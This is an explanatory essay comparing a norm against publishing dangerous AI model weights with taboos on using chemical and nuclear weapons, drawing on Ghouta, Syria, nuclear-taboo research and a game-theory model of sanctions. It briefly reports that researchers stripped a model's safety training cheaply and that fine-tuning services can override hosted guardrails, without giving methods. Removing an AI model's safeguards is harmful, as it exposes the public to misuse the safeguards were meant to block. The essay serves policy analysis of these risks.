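# Norms against releasing dangerous AI model weights compared with taboos on using weapons

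## What do the two norms forbid, and why is a release of weights final?

A norm against releasing dangerous AI model weights is an expectation that developers will not publish the trained parameters of AI models that exceed some level of danger. Taboos on weapons are much older expectations that restrain states from using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even when an attack would help them militarily. The taboo on chemical weapons has survived several violations, so it is an obvious place to look for lessons about AI. How far those lessons apply depends on what happens after someone breaks the norm.

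On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-controlled suburb of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, and according to Just Security, a UN commission of inquiry later found that the perpetrators likely had access to a chemical weapons stockpile. In a survey of experts by Young (2018), the toxicologist Alastair Hay puts the death toll at over 1,400. The attack prompted the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to act, and by January 2016, according to Alimehri (2016), Syria had destroyed its declared stockpile. Chemical attacks still continued, and sarin killed people again in April 2017. But each attack required a new order, which someone could have refused to give, and between attacks other governments had time to threaten, bargain and send inspectors.

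In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and modify. In late September the American developer Anthropic argued that this free availability makes the model a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial stake in the argument, so its claim needs independent support. If the claim is right, though, Z.ai could not undo the release by apologising, deleting the files from its own pages and promising not to repeat the mistake, because everyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

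### Weights, hosted access and release

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a set of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

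The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access that developers give outsiders to a model. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, a company offers hosted access, where people use a chatbot or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay on machines the company controls. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on extra data). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run them on their own computer or a rented server. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers do not release the training data and code. Withholding these makes the models harder to reproduce from scratch but does little to limit what a person can do with the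 weights.

Bengio and colleagues use "model release" for any way of making a model available to others. The norm covers only releases that make the weights publicly downloadable, so it does not apply to launching a chatbot.

### What a developer loses on release

Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's computers, and most of the host's safety controls depend on that. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these controls: a host can monitor usage, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. For example, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development, banned accounts that had misused the model, and used its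 findings to strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI has gone further and withdrawn a whole update to its hosted model GPT-4o. It released the update in April 2025, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Users download that model over three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw it.

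A downloaded copy runs on the user's own hardware and sends no data to the developer, so the developer cannot detect or investigate abuse. The developer also has no account to ban and no way to limit the number of requests, which depends only on the user's hardware. Filters that screen questions and answers can ship with the weights, but the user can switch them off. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. The developer can also delete its own download page, but that does not remove the copies people already have.

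Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so this protection remains after release, but it is weak. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Passing a safety test before release is therefore poor evidence about the altered copies that circulate afterwards. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 accounts for part of this problem. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company judges downloadable models separately from its hosted services and requires downloadable models to be tested without service-level safeguards, since users could run them that way.

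Licences do not prevent misuse once weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions in the licence.

Controls on hosted models also fail. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's guardrails, and that hosts see little of what happens downstream. But a host that discovers such a failure can still close the account or the service.

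### Why nobody can recall a copied file

Syria could destroy its declared stockpile because the stockpile consisted of particular materials in particular places, and each container destroyed reduced what remained. Downloading model weights, by contrast, makes a perfect copy and leaves the original in place. The new holder can make more copies at almost no cost, store them on a private drive or upload them to another site. Recalling the model would require a complete list of holders, the consent of every holder or legal power over them in every country, and proof that no backup remained. Nobody has such a list, and a single missed copy is enough to restart distribution.

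Bengio and colleagues also conclude that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. They say that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes it significantly harder for casual malicious users to get, but that motivated actors can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. This description has some credibility because the framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself. The framework also covers the case in which a developer learns only after release that a model is too dangerous. Since the weights can no longer be retrieved, the wider ecosystem has to respond, including, for instance, the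 platforms that distribute models.

Users of open-weight models possess the files, which explains both much of the models' appeal and the developer's loss of control. It accounts for all five distinctive properties of open-weight models listed in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Three of these are reasons people want the models, namely broader access, greater customisability and the ability to run and adapt a model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use.

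Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that one such actor could strip the safeguards and repost the result for ordinary users to run.

Theft would be as final as release, because thieves could copy stolen weights as freely as anyone can copy published ones. A norm against release covers only weights that developers publish deliberately. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

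### Norm, taboo and defection

A norm is a shared expectation about how certain actors ought to behave. It can exist without a treaty, although states often write norms into treaties. A use taboo is an unusually strong norm, under which people treat using a weapon as unthinkable or disgraceful, whatever the military gain. The taboo on gas grew partly out of the First World War, in which nearly 125,000 tons of chemical agents killed 100,000 soldiers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council says moral revulsion at the war helped build global support for the taboo. Defection is an act that breaks a norm others are keeping. The gas attack on Ghouta was a clear example. It came 25 years after Iraq's 1988 attacks on the Kurds, which Hay describes as the last large-scale use before it.

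The release norm is at a much earlier stage. DeepSeek's policy is to withhold weights in the highest risk tier unless the company has documented a sufficient safety margin below its red lines, which are fixed levels of dangerous capability. Z.ai gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before it published the full weights. So far these are the practices of single companies. They would amount to a norm once developers expected them of one another and objected when a company didn't follow them, which requires some agreement about which models are too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to open. The dispute over GLM-5.3 suggests that developers still lack a common standard. Z.ai followed a procedure, but Anthropic still judged the outcome dangerous. The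 release is hard to call a defection because the two companies had never agreed on a rule.

### Possession, transfer and use

Weapons law distinguishes between possessing a weapon, transferring it and using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to stockpile it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to transfer any. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession, transfer and use.

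The act that a release norm forbids most resembles a weapons transfer, except that the weights go to everyone at once. A state that ships nerve agent to an ally chooses the recipient, gives up what it ships and can threaten to stop supplies. By contrast, a developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy, cannot choose among recipients and may never learn who most of them are. The norm still allows a developer to train a dangerous model, keep it, study it and sell hosted access with safeguards. Nor does it govern use, since a criminal who attacks a hospital's computers with a model's help is breaking other rules.

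Lessons from taboos on using weapons are harder to apply to releasing weights, because the harm from a release reaches victims through another person's choice to misuse the model. When a gas attack horrifies people, they blame whoever ordered it. A developer that publishes weights has attacked nobody, and often has respectable reasons for publishing, such as giving more researchers access.

### The two norms side by side

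The two norms also differ in how many actors could break them. A chemical attack requires a toxic agent and a means of delivering it, and probably a stockpile if it is on the scale of Ghouta, while breaking the release norm requires a capable model and an upload. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights.

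| | Taboo on using chemical weapons | Norm against releasing dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | States and armed groups with chemical agents and a way to deliver them | Any developer with a sufficiently capable model |
| What one breach changes | People die; the norm may weaken or gain support, depending on the response | That model becomes available to anyone with the hardware to run it |
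| When harm appears | Within minutes or hours, at a known place | Later, if at all, and wherever someone misuses a copy |
| Who sees compliance | Attacks leave victims and chemical traces, but attackers can deny responsibility | Everyone sees a publication and usually who made it, but only testing shows whether the model was over the line |
| What anyone can reverse | Stockpiles, weapons programmes and the decision to attack again | Official download pages and plans for future models, but not the copies already made |

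After the sarin attack on civilians in Ghouta, the dispute was over who had done it, because such an attack was clearly forbidden. The publisher of an open release normally identifies itself, so the dispute is over whether it did anything wrong. Delay makes that dispute harder to settle. The harm from a gas attack is evident from the attack itself, but if a model causes no incidents for months after its release, it may be harmless, or it may be dangerous and not yet put to serious use.

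### Irreversible harm and irreversible availability

When a gas attack violates the weapons taboo, the harm is as irreparable as any that a released model might cause, and more certain. No later disarmament makes up for the deaths at Ghouta.

After a weapon has been used once, outsiders can still influence whether it is used again. Shortly after Ghouta, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the attack's effect on the role of chemical weapons would depend primarily on the responses to it. According to E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, many commentators later concluded that those responses had reinforced the norm, even though the threatened American, French and British strikes never came. After a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can no longer stop people from getting the model, though they can still decide whether to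 misuse it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breach has a 5% chance of happening in any year. A weapons taboo would then be violated about once every twenty years. A violation in the third year would still leave a 95% chance that the fourth passes without one, provided that violation had not weakened the norm. But for a single withheld model, the chance that its weights are still private after $n$ years is $0.95^n$, or about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. Once a breach has happened, that chance is zero for every later year.

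A released model stays available permanently, but it may never hurt anyone. Whether it does depends on what it can do, who has the hardware to run it and how well the likely targets defend themselves. The last two can change a good deal after the release, so the danger may not be permanent.

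## What holds a taboo on weapon use in place, and how does it survive violations?

A weapons taboo survives a violation only if most governments still choose not to use the weapon afterwards. Political scientists have proposed several reasons for this restraint. Governments may fear that the enemy will respond with the same weapon, dread the disgrace, or see their country as one that doesn't do such things. Restraint is also easier to maintain when everyone can recognise the line and nobody has crossed it for many years. Scholars disagree about how much each of these factors contributes. Their relative importance matters for any norm modelled on the taboos, because a violation weakens some of them much more than others.

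### Fear of retaliation in kind

Deterrence is the simplest explanation. A government that could use gas or nuclear weapons holds back because its enemy could do the same in return. In the Second World War the two sides warned each other that they would answer gas with gas, and the armies in Europe did not use it against each other. Schelling (2005), in his Nobel Prize lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, gives a similar account of the United States and the Soviet Union. The prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war look unwise except in the worst military emergency, and no such emergency came.

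But governments have also held back when the other side could not retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists wars in which nobody used gas even though there was no threat of such retaliation, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam. Its most striking case is the Pacific in the Second World War. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, although it would have been enormously effective there and Japan posed no threat of responding with it.

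Deterrence leaves a similar gap in explaining the nuclear record. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons. It believed its conventional forces were weak, yet it used no nuclear weapons during crises over Berlin, Korea and the Taiwan Strait. In the 1991 Gulf War, American officials effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, therefore calls the deterrence account of non-use either wrong or incomplete. "Incomplete" seems fairer, since fear of retaliation explains well why the superpowers did not attack each other.

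Deterrence also does not explain why governments feared gas in particular. Firebombing and submarine attacks on civilian ships were also horrible, and the enemy could retaliate in kind, yet both sides carried them out. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas could work as a special deterrent only because people already regarded it as a special weapon.

A second sceptical explanation is that states give up only weapons they don't much need. Gas depends on the wind and burdens supply lines, and soldiers can protect themselves against it better than against most modern weapons. Price and Tannenwald reply that militaries have often judged gas useful. They accept that armies were poorly prepared for chemical warfare in 1939, but attribute much of this to legal and moral opposition between the wars. They concede more about nuclear weapons, accepting that American leaders at various times doubted the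 bombs would work well on the battlefield, had too few of them, worried about allied opinion, or were lucky in how a crisis turned out.

Some critics add that the United States never fought a war in which its vital interests were at stake, so the taboo never met a hard test. Price and Tannenwald answer that American leaders in the 1950s contemplated nuclear use over much smaller interests, whereas people now generally assume that only the direst circumstances could justify it. Leaders have become less willing to consider nuclear use, but we can't tell from this what they would do if they were about to lose a major war.

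### Stigma and national identity

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. By this she means the belief that first use is wrong, as distinct from non-use itself. She looks for evidence of the belief in public opinion, diplomatic statements, treaties, military policy and leaders' private moral worries.

Few Americans in 1945 thought it was wrong to use atomic weapons, and about 86% of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Japan. Tannenwald explains that the attacks seemed similar to earlier bombing, since the firebombing of Tokyo in March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. President Truman was less comfortable with the atomic bombings than his reputation suggests. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he halted further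 atomic bombings and told his cabinet he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In 1946 he put the bombs under a civilian commission instead of in military custody, which set them apart from ordinary weapons.

Other people built the stigma on top of that. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons alongside lethal chemical and biological ones. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in discrediting a weapon its rival depended on, but Tannenwald argues that Soviet propaganda worked partly because activists in the West and governments of developing countries were making the same case. The American government resisted the taboo throughout this period because it wanted to stay free to use the weapons. So a norm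 can grow against the wishes of the most powerful state it restrains, although this one took decades. By 1994 American approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen to just over half.

In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed such a weapon. Price and Tannenwald say the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. After the First World War, chemical companies and the military's gas-warfare departments exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened people so much that demand for a ban grew. The diplomats who wrote the Geneva Protocol of 1925 could then present it as the renewal of an old rule, which was easier to agree on than a new one.

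National identity, like stigma, helps sustain a taboo. Leaders want to think well of their country, and they can come to see a weapon as beneath it. Price and Tannenwald think American leaders increasingly saw nuclear weapons as disproportionate, and that using them therefore conflicted with their view of the United States as a moral nation. For gas, the relevant identity was being a "civilised" state.

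The Hague ban left many people unprotected because it applied only in wars between states that had accepted it. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, applied the idea of civilisation to his critics instead, defending his country's use of gas by telling them that they lived on a civilised and peaceful continent.

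### A clear line and a growing record

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some American planners saw no reason why the taboo should cover these small weapons. Schelling takes their doubts seriously, including the question of why it would have been so awful to use three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, in 1954.

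One argument against using even small nuclear weapons was that nuclear weapons were simply different, and that anyone who had to ask why would not understand. The more analytical argument was that everyone can tell whether a state has kept a rule of "no nuclear weapons", but once a state has used a small one, there is no obvious limit on size or target for the next state to observe. Schelling recalls that people sometimes compared using a small nuclear weapon to a recovering alcoholic having one little drink.

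The argument helped keep the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that would kill mainly by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings, at the design stage. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed less terrible, and that this would weaken the barrier to using larger nuclear weapons. Schelling found that American arms controllers rejected even a scheme to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. They gave no argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) examines low-yield nuclear weapons with precise guidance, a newer case, and finds that different explanations of non-use lead to very different forecasts. A focus on the taboo suggests that states will continue to avoid nuclear weapons, but the lower cost of these weapons and their supposed ability to spare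 civilians could lead to nuclear use.

The rule against using gas is just as sweeping, and it was also a choice. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use instead. According to Price and Tannenwald, his ban became the direct basis for the Geneva Protocol, although the Washington treaty never came into effect.

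A taboo on using a weapon becomes harder to break with each year that nobody breaks it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. In 1964, President Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and pointed to the "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one. The phrase struck Schelling because Johnson treated those years as something the United States had invested in and could lose. When the Soviet Union was losing its war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, Schelling never came across any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there.

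The original reasons for restraint may have little to do with morality. Tannenwald's account allows for a scarcity of nuclear bombs, lack of readiness and chance. But if non-use continues for long enough, it becomes a convention that people feel obliged to follow. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price describes the same process for gas, in which a kind of dotted line around 1900 had become a solid red one a century later.

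A government that dislikes a record of non-use can also try to end it on purpose, and a first breach is most dangerous to the taboo when it looks like a success. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Dulles and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, hoped a successful atomic strike at Dien Bien Phu would not only save the French but also make atomic bombs internationally acceptable.

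### Do ordinary people share the taboo?

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether most Americans would reject nuclear use even when it offered a military advantage, as they should if it had become unthinkable. Respondents read about a possible strike on al-Qaeda, and the researchers varied how effective nuclear weapons would be at destroying the target compared with conventional ones. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds were equally effective, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

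Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then built a harder case modeled on 1945. They gave mock Associated Press articles to three nationally representative groups of American adults (Washington Monthly). In the story, Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States can then either invade and lose about 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city.

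About 60% of survey respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Approval was still almost 60% when the expected toll rose to two million, Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017). Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murderers, according to Stanford News (2017). Another version of the scenario added an equally effective diplomatic settlement, and Sagan presented the responses to it as the good news.

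These results have held up reasonably well in later work. Schwartz (2024) tested a prediction in NSC-68, a 1950 American policy paper, that foreigners would condemn an American nuclear attack far more than Americans would. He used survey experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. In Lawfare, he reports that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack than when the respondent's own country did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by foreign countries. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, though, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would judge an attack that risked a nuclear reply.

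*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that use variations of the Iran story. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that their preferences depend on context, ways of thinking and personal quirks. It warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) doubt how much such surveys can show, because the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. They based their own experiment on Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

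The surveys rule out the idea that deep popular revulsion makes nuclear use politically impossible in the United States, but they are weaker evidence about presidents. A respondent who approves of a strike in a mock article has heard from no allied government, will not be blamed for the dead, and will not have to live with what other countries do next. Press and colleagues found that Americans who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This practical concern looks much more like Schelling's growing record of non-use than like moral horror. It also depends on there being later wars in which the precedent could matter.

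### Does compliance depend on what the enemy does?

Surveys ask people about hypothetical wars, but James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) uses data on how states behaved in interstate wars of the twentieth century. The data cover several areas of the law, including chemical weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians. For each pair of opponents, coders rated how well each side complied with the rules in each area. Morrow measured reciprocity by how closely one side's compliance followed the other's on the same issue.

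One study found that states tended to keep the rules of war when their opponents kept them and to break them when their opponents did. The connection was strong, especially when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Reciprocity worked less well where individual soldiers could break the rules on their own, as in the treatment of prisoners and civilians. A government may be unable to stop such violations, and the enemy may be unable to tell whether the government ordered them.

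Two opponents could also behave alike because the war was brutal for some other reason, so the correlation cannot all be attributed to threats of retaliation. But the effect of joint ratification suggests that treaties do more than express good intentions. Under a treaty, each side knows what counts as a violation and what the other side has promised. Reciprocity of this kind also depends on the opponents continuing to meet, since a threat of later retaliation means little to a state that expects no further encounters.

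Morrow's result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a taboo. If states kept the rules only as long as their enemies did, a single violation would free everyone to break them. Tannenwald discusses norms that work like this, which the political scientist Ward Thomas calls "convention-dependent". In her view, one state's violation of a real taboo does not give other states permission to violate it. She argues that if a rogue state used a nuclear weapon against American troops, the United States would have strong reasons to answer with conventional weapons, so that nuclear use remained something only "barbarians" did. Both kinds of restraint probably operate at once in most wars. Reciprocity matters more between well-matched enemies, while restraint has to come mostly from stigma when one side cannot hit back.

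### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq used gas repeatedly during its war with Iran and then against its own Kurdish population. Other governments reacted weakly. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, sees this weak response as part of a long pattern of industrialised countries quietly tolerating chemical weapons outside their own part of the world.

Iraq's own behaviour did less damage to the norm than one might expect. It did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general rule against chemical weapons and was only defending its territory. It never claimed that gas was no worse than other weapons, as others had. Germany argued in the First World War that gas was no crueller than smashing soldiers to pieces with artillery, and Senator David Reed claimed during the American debate over the Geneva Protocol that gas was the more humane weapon. Price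 has pointed out that violators who deny what they have done help to confirm that it is aberrant.

Governments repaired the taboo after the war by agreeing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliged states to destroy their stockpiles and created an international organisation to verify that they did. Price treats the convention as a response to Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds. Those attacks are only part of the explanation, because the end of the Cold War also made such a treaty much easier to negotiate.

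### Syria from 2013

The reaction to the Ghouta attack was much stronger. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that outside governments had not acted over more than 100,000 deaths in the Syrian war, but did act over chemical weapons. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up the stockpile it declared. Both sides in the war denied having used chemical weapons. That autumn, Price concluded that the attack was reinforcing the taboo and that other governments were not lining up to use chemical weapons too.

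He was too optimistic about Syria itself. The government had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and many of the later attacks used chlorine. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government for the sarin attack of April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days of that attack, and struck again with Britain and France after another chemical attack in April 2018. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the joint investigation in late 2017 with a veto in the UN Security Council.

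Other governments got around the veto in June 2018, when the OPCW's member states gave the organisation authority to identify attackers itself. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any country. The penalty was mild compared with the offence. It mattered mainly because a large majority of the states that voted had formally found that Syria broke the rule.

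Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 with the suspension still in place. The new authorities promised to cooperate, the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began to look for what Assad had hidden. The organisation believed that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme. The new government had no need to defend the old attacks, so it allowed inspections that years of pressure on Assad had not secured.

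So the norm held much better among other governments than it did in Syria, though not completely. The Islamic State group used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, and in 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. But no government has gone back to openly arguing that gas is an ordinary weapon.

### What repair needs

General research on norms helps explain why denial did less damage than open defiance. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), distinguish between disputes over how a norm applies and disputes over whether it is valid. When states argue about whether a particular act broke the rule, they usually take the rule for granted, and the argument can even make it clearer. A norm is in more danger when states reject the obligation itself. Dulles attacked the rule when he called the distinction between nuclear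 and other weapons false, whereas Syria's dispute with the OPCW was about who had done what.

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn's *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) examines norms that did not recover from violations. In their account, a norm starts to decline when some states break it and nobody punishes them. Other states conclude that they can break it too, and each new violation makes the next one easier. By this reasoning, the weak response to Iraq endangered the ban on gas, and the new convention helped to avert that danger. A sanction that fails to stop the original violator can still be worth imposing if it persuades other states not to break the norm.

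How the nuclear taboo would survive a violation remains guesswork, since nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Schelling asks whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used them in Korea, or Nixon in Vietnam, and says we do not know. Perhaps people would have felt the horror of Hiroshima again, and more strongly. Or perhaps the weapons would have proved effective against an enemy that had none, and generals elsewhere would have taken note.

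Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo's survival after a nuclear weapon was used would depend on who used it and why. Other states could treat a terrorist attack or an accident as an aberration and tighten the rules. The damage to the taboo from a deliberate strike by a major power such as the United States would be much harder to contain. It would depend on whether the attacker's survival was at stake, how many civilians died and what lesson other governments drew. She considers the nuclear taboo more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives many violations because they can stay secret and a large society continues to condemn them. A nuclear attack would be public, and international society has few members and weak means of stopping others from copying it.

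Repairing the taboo therefore requires people to recognise that someone has broken it, and works much better when investigators can identify the violator. Enough governments must condemn and punish the attack without copying it, and it must not look like a success worth repeating. Above all, the violator and everyone else must face the choice of whether to use the weapon again. Destroying Syria's declared sarin helped because Assad could no longer use it, and the OPCW's suspension was a warning to governments that could still decide whether to order an attack. Neither measure would have achieved much if the first rocket to land in Ghouta had given a permanent supply of sarin to anyone who wanted it.

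## Does punishment still deter when the act cannot be undone?

When two enemies both have poison gas, each may hold back because the other would retaliate in kind. Game theorists model this kind of restraint as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which gives an exact condition for when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter both sides. With a few changes, the same game also shows how much of that threat remains when the forbidden act is publishing an AI model's weights.

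### How a threat keeps two rivals cooperating

In each round of the game, two players choose whether to cooperate (here, to hold back) or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff $R$. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff, $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets the highest payoff, $T$, and the other player gets the lowest.

Suppose $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and the lowest payoff is 0. If the game lasts one round, each player does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

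Repetition can change this, provided that the players don't know which round will be the last. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value a player puts on receiving a payoff of 1 in the next round instead of now. It is low if the player is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets $R$ in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. A player who defects gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

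$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the drop from the cheating payoff to the payoff under permanent retaliation. With the numbers above, $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. At $\delta=0.9$, cooperating forever is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At $\delta=0.3$, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

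Permanent retaliation is harsher than most of what governments do. The players could instead punish a defection for two rounds and then go back to cooperating. With the same payoffs, this works if $\delta$ is at least about 0.62, so the players must be somewhat more patient than under permanent retaliation. Temporary punishment also gives an offender a reason to cooperate again, because doing so brings back the higher payoff.

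### What changes when the act is a release

Now suppose a developer has trained a model that it should not publish under the release norm, and that its payoff from withholding the weights is zero. Publishing brings a one-off gain $B$, which covers everything the developer values about the release, such as publicity, new customers or the satisfaction of supporting open research. In every period after that, some people misuse the model and the developer bears a share of the harm, $h$, for instance when criminals use the model to attack its own systems.

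A rival that wanted to retaliate in kind would have to publish an equivalent model. This might take some users away from the first developer, but it would add little harm, because criminals would already have a model they could use. Publishing a more dangerous model would add harm, but the rival and everyone else would suffer too. By contrast, an army that answers gas with gas hits the soldiers who attacked it. The developer therefore has little reason to fear retaliation in kind, only outside sanctions such as fines or lost market access.

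Let $s$ be the cost of these sanctions to the developer in each period, and $q$ the chance that anyone imposes them. The release then has an expected cost of $h+qs$ in every period, starting at once and never ending. The developer abstains only if

$$B \le \frac{h+qs}{1-\delta}.$$

If $\delta=0.9$, $h=0.2$, $q=0.5$ and $s=1$, the right-hand side is $0.7/0.1=7$, so the developer withholds the model unless it would gain more than 7 by publishing. Without sanctions, the limit is 2. These numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but the example shows how much the limit depends on $q$ and $\delta$.

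| Chance of being sanctioned ($q$) | Limit on $B$ if $\delta=0.5$ | Limit on $B$ if $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 12 |

The limit without sanctions is low because the developer bears only a small part of the harm. If the harm to the world is 20 per period and the developer bears 1% of it, $h$ is 0.2, the value used above. At $\delta=0.9$, the total discounted harm to the world is 200, yet a developer that faces no sanctions will publish for any gain above 2. A more patient developer would still bear only 1% of the harm, because a higher $\delta$ raises both figures in proportion.

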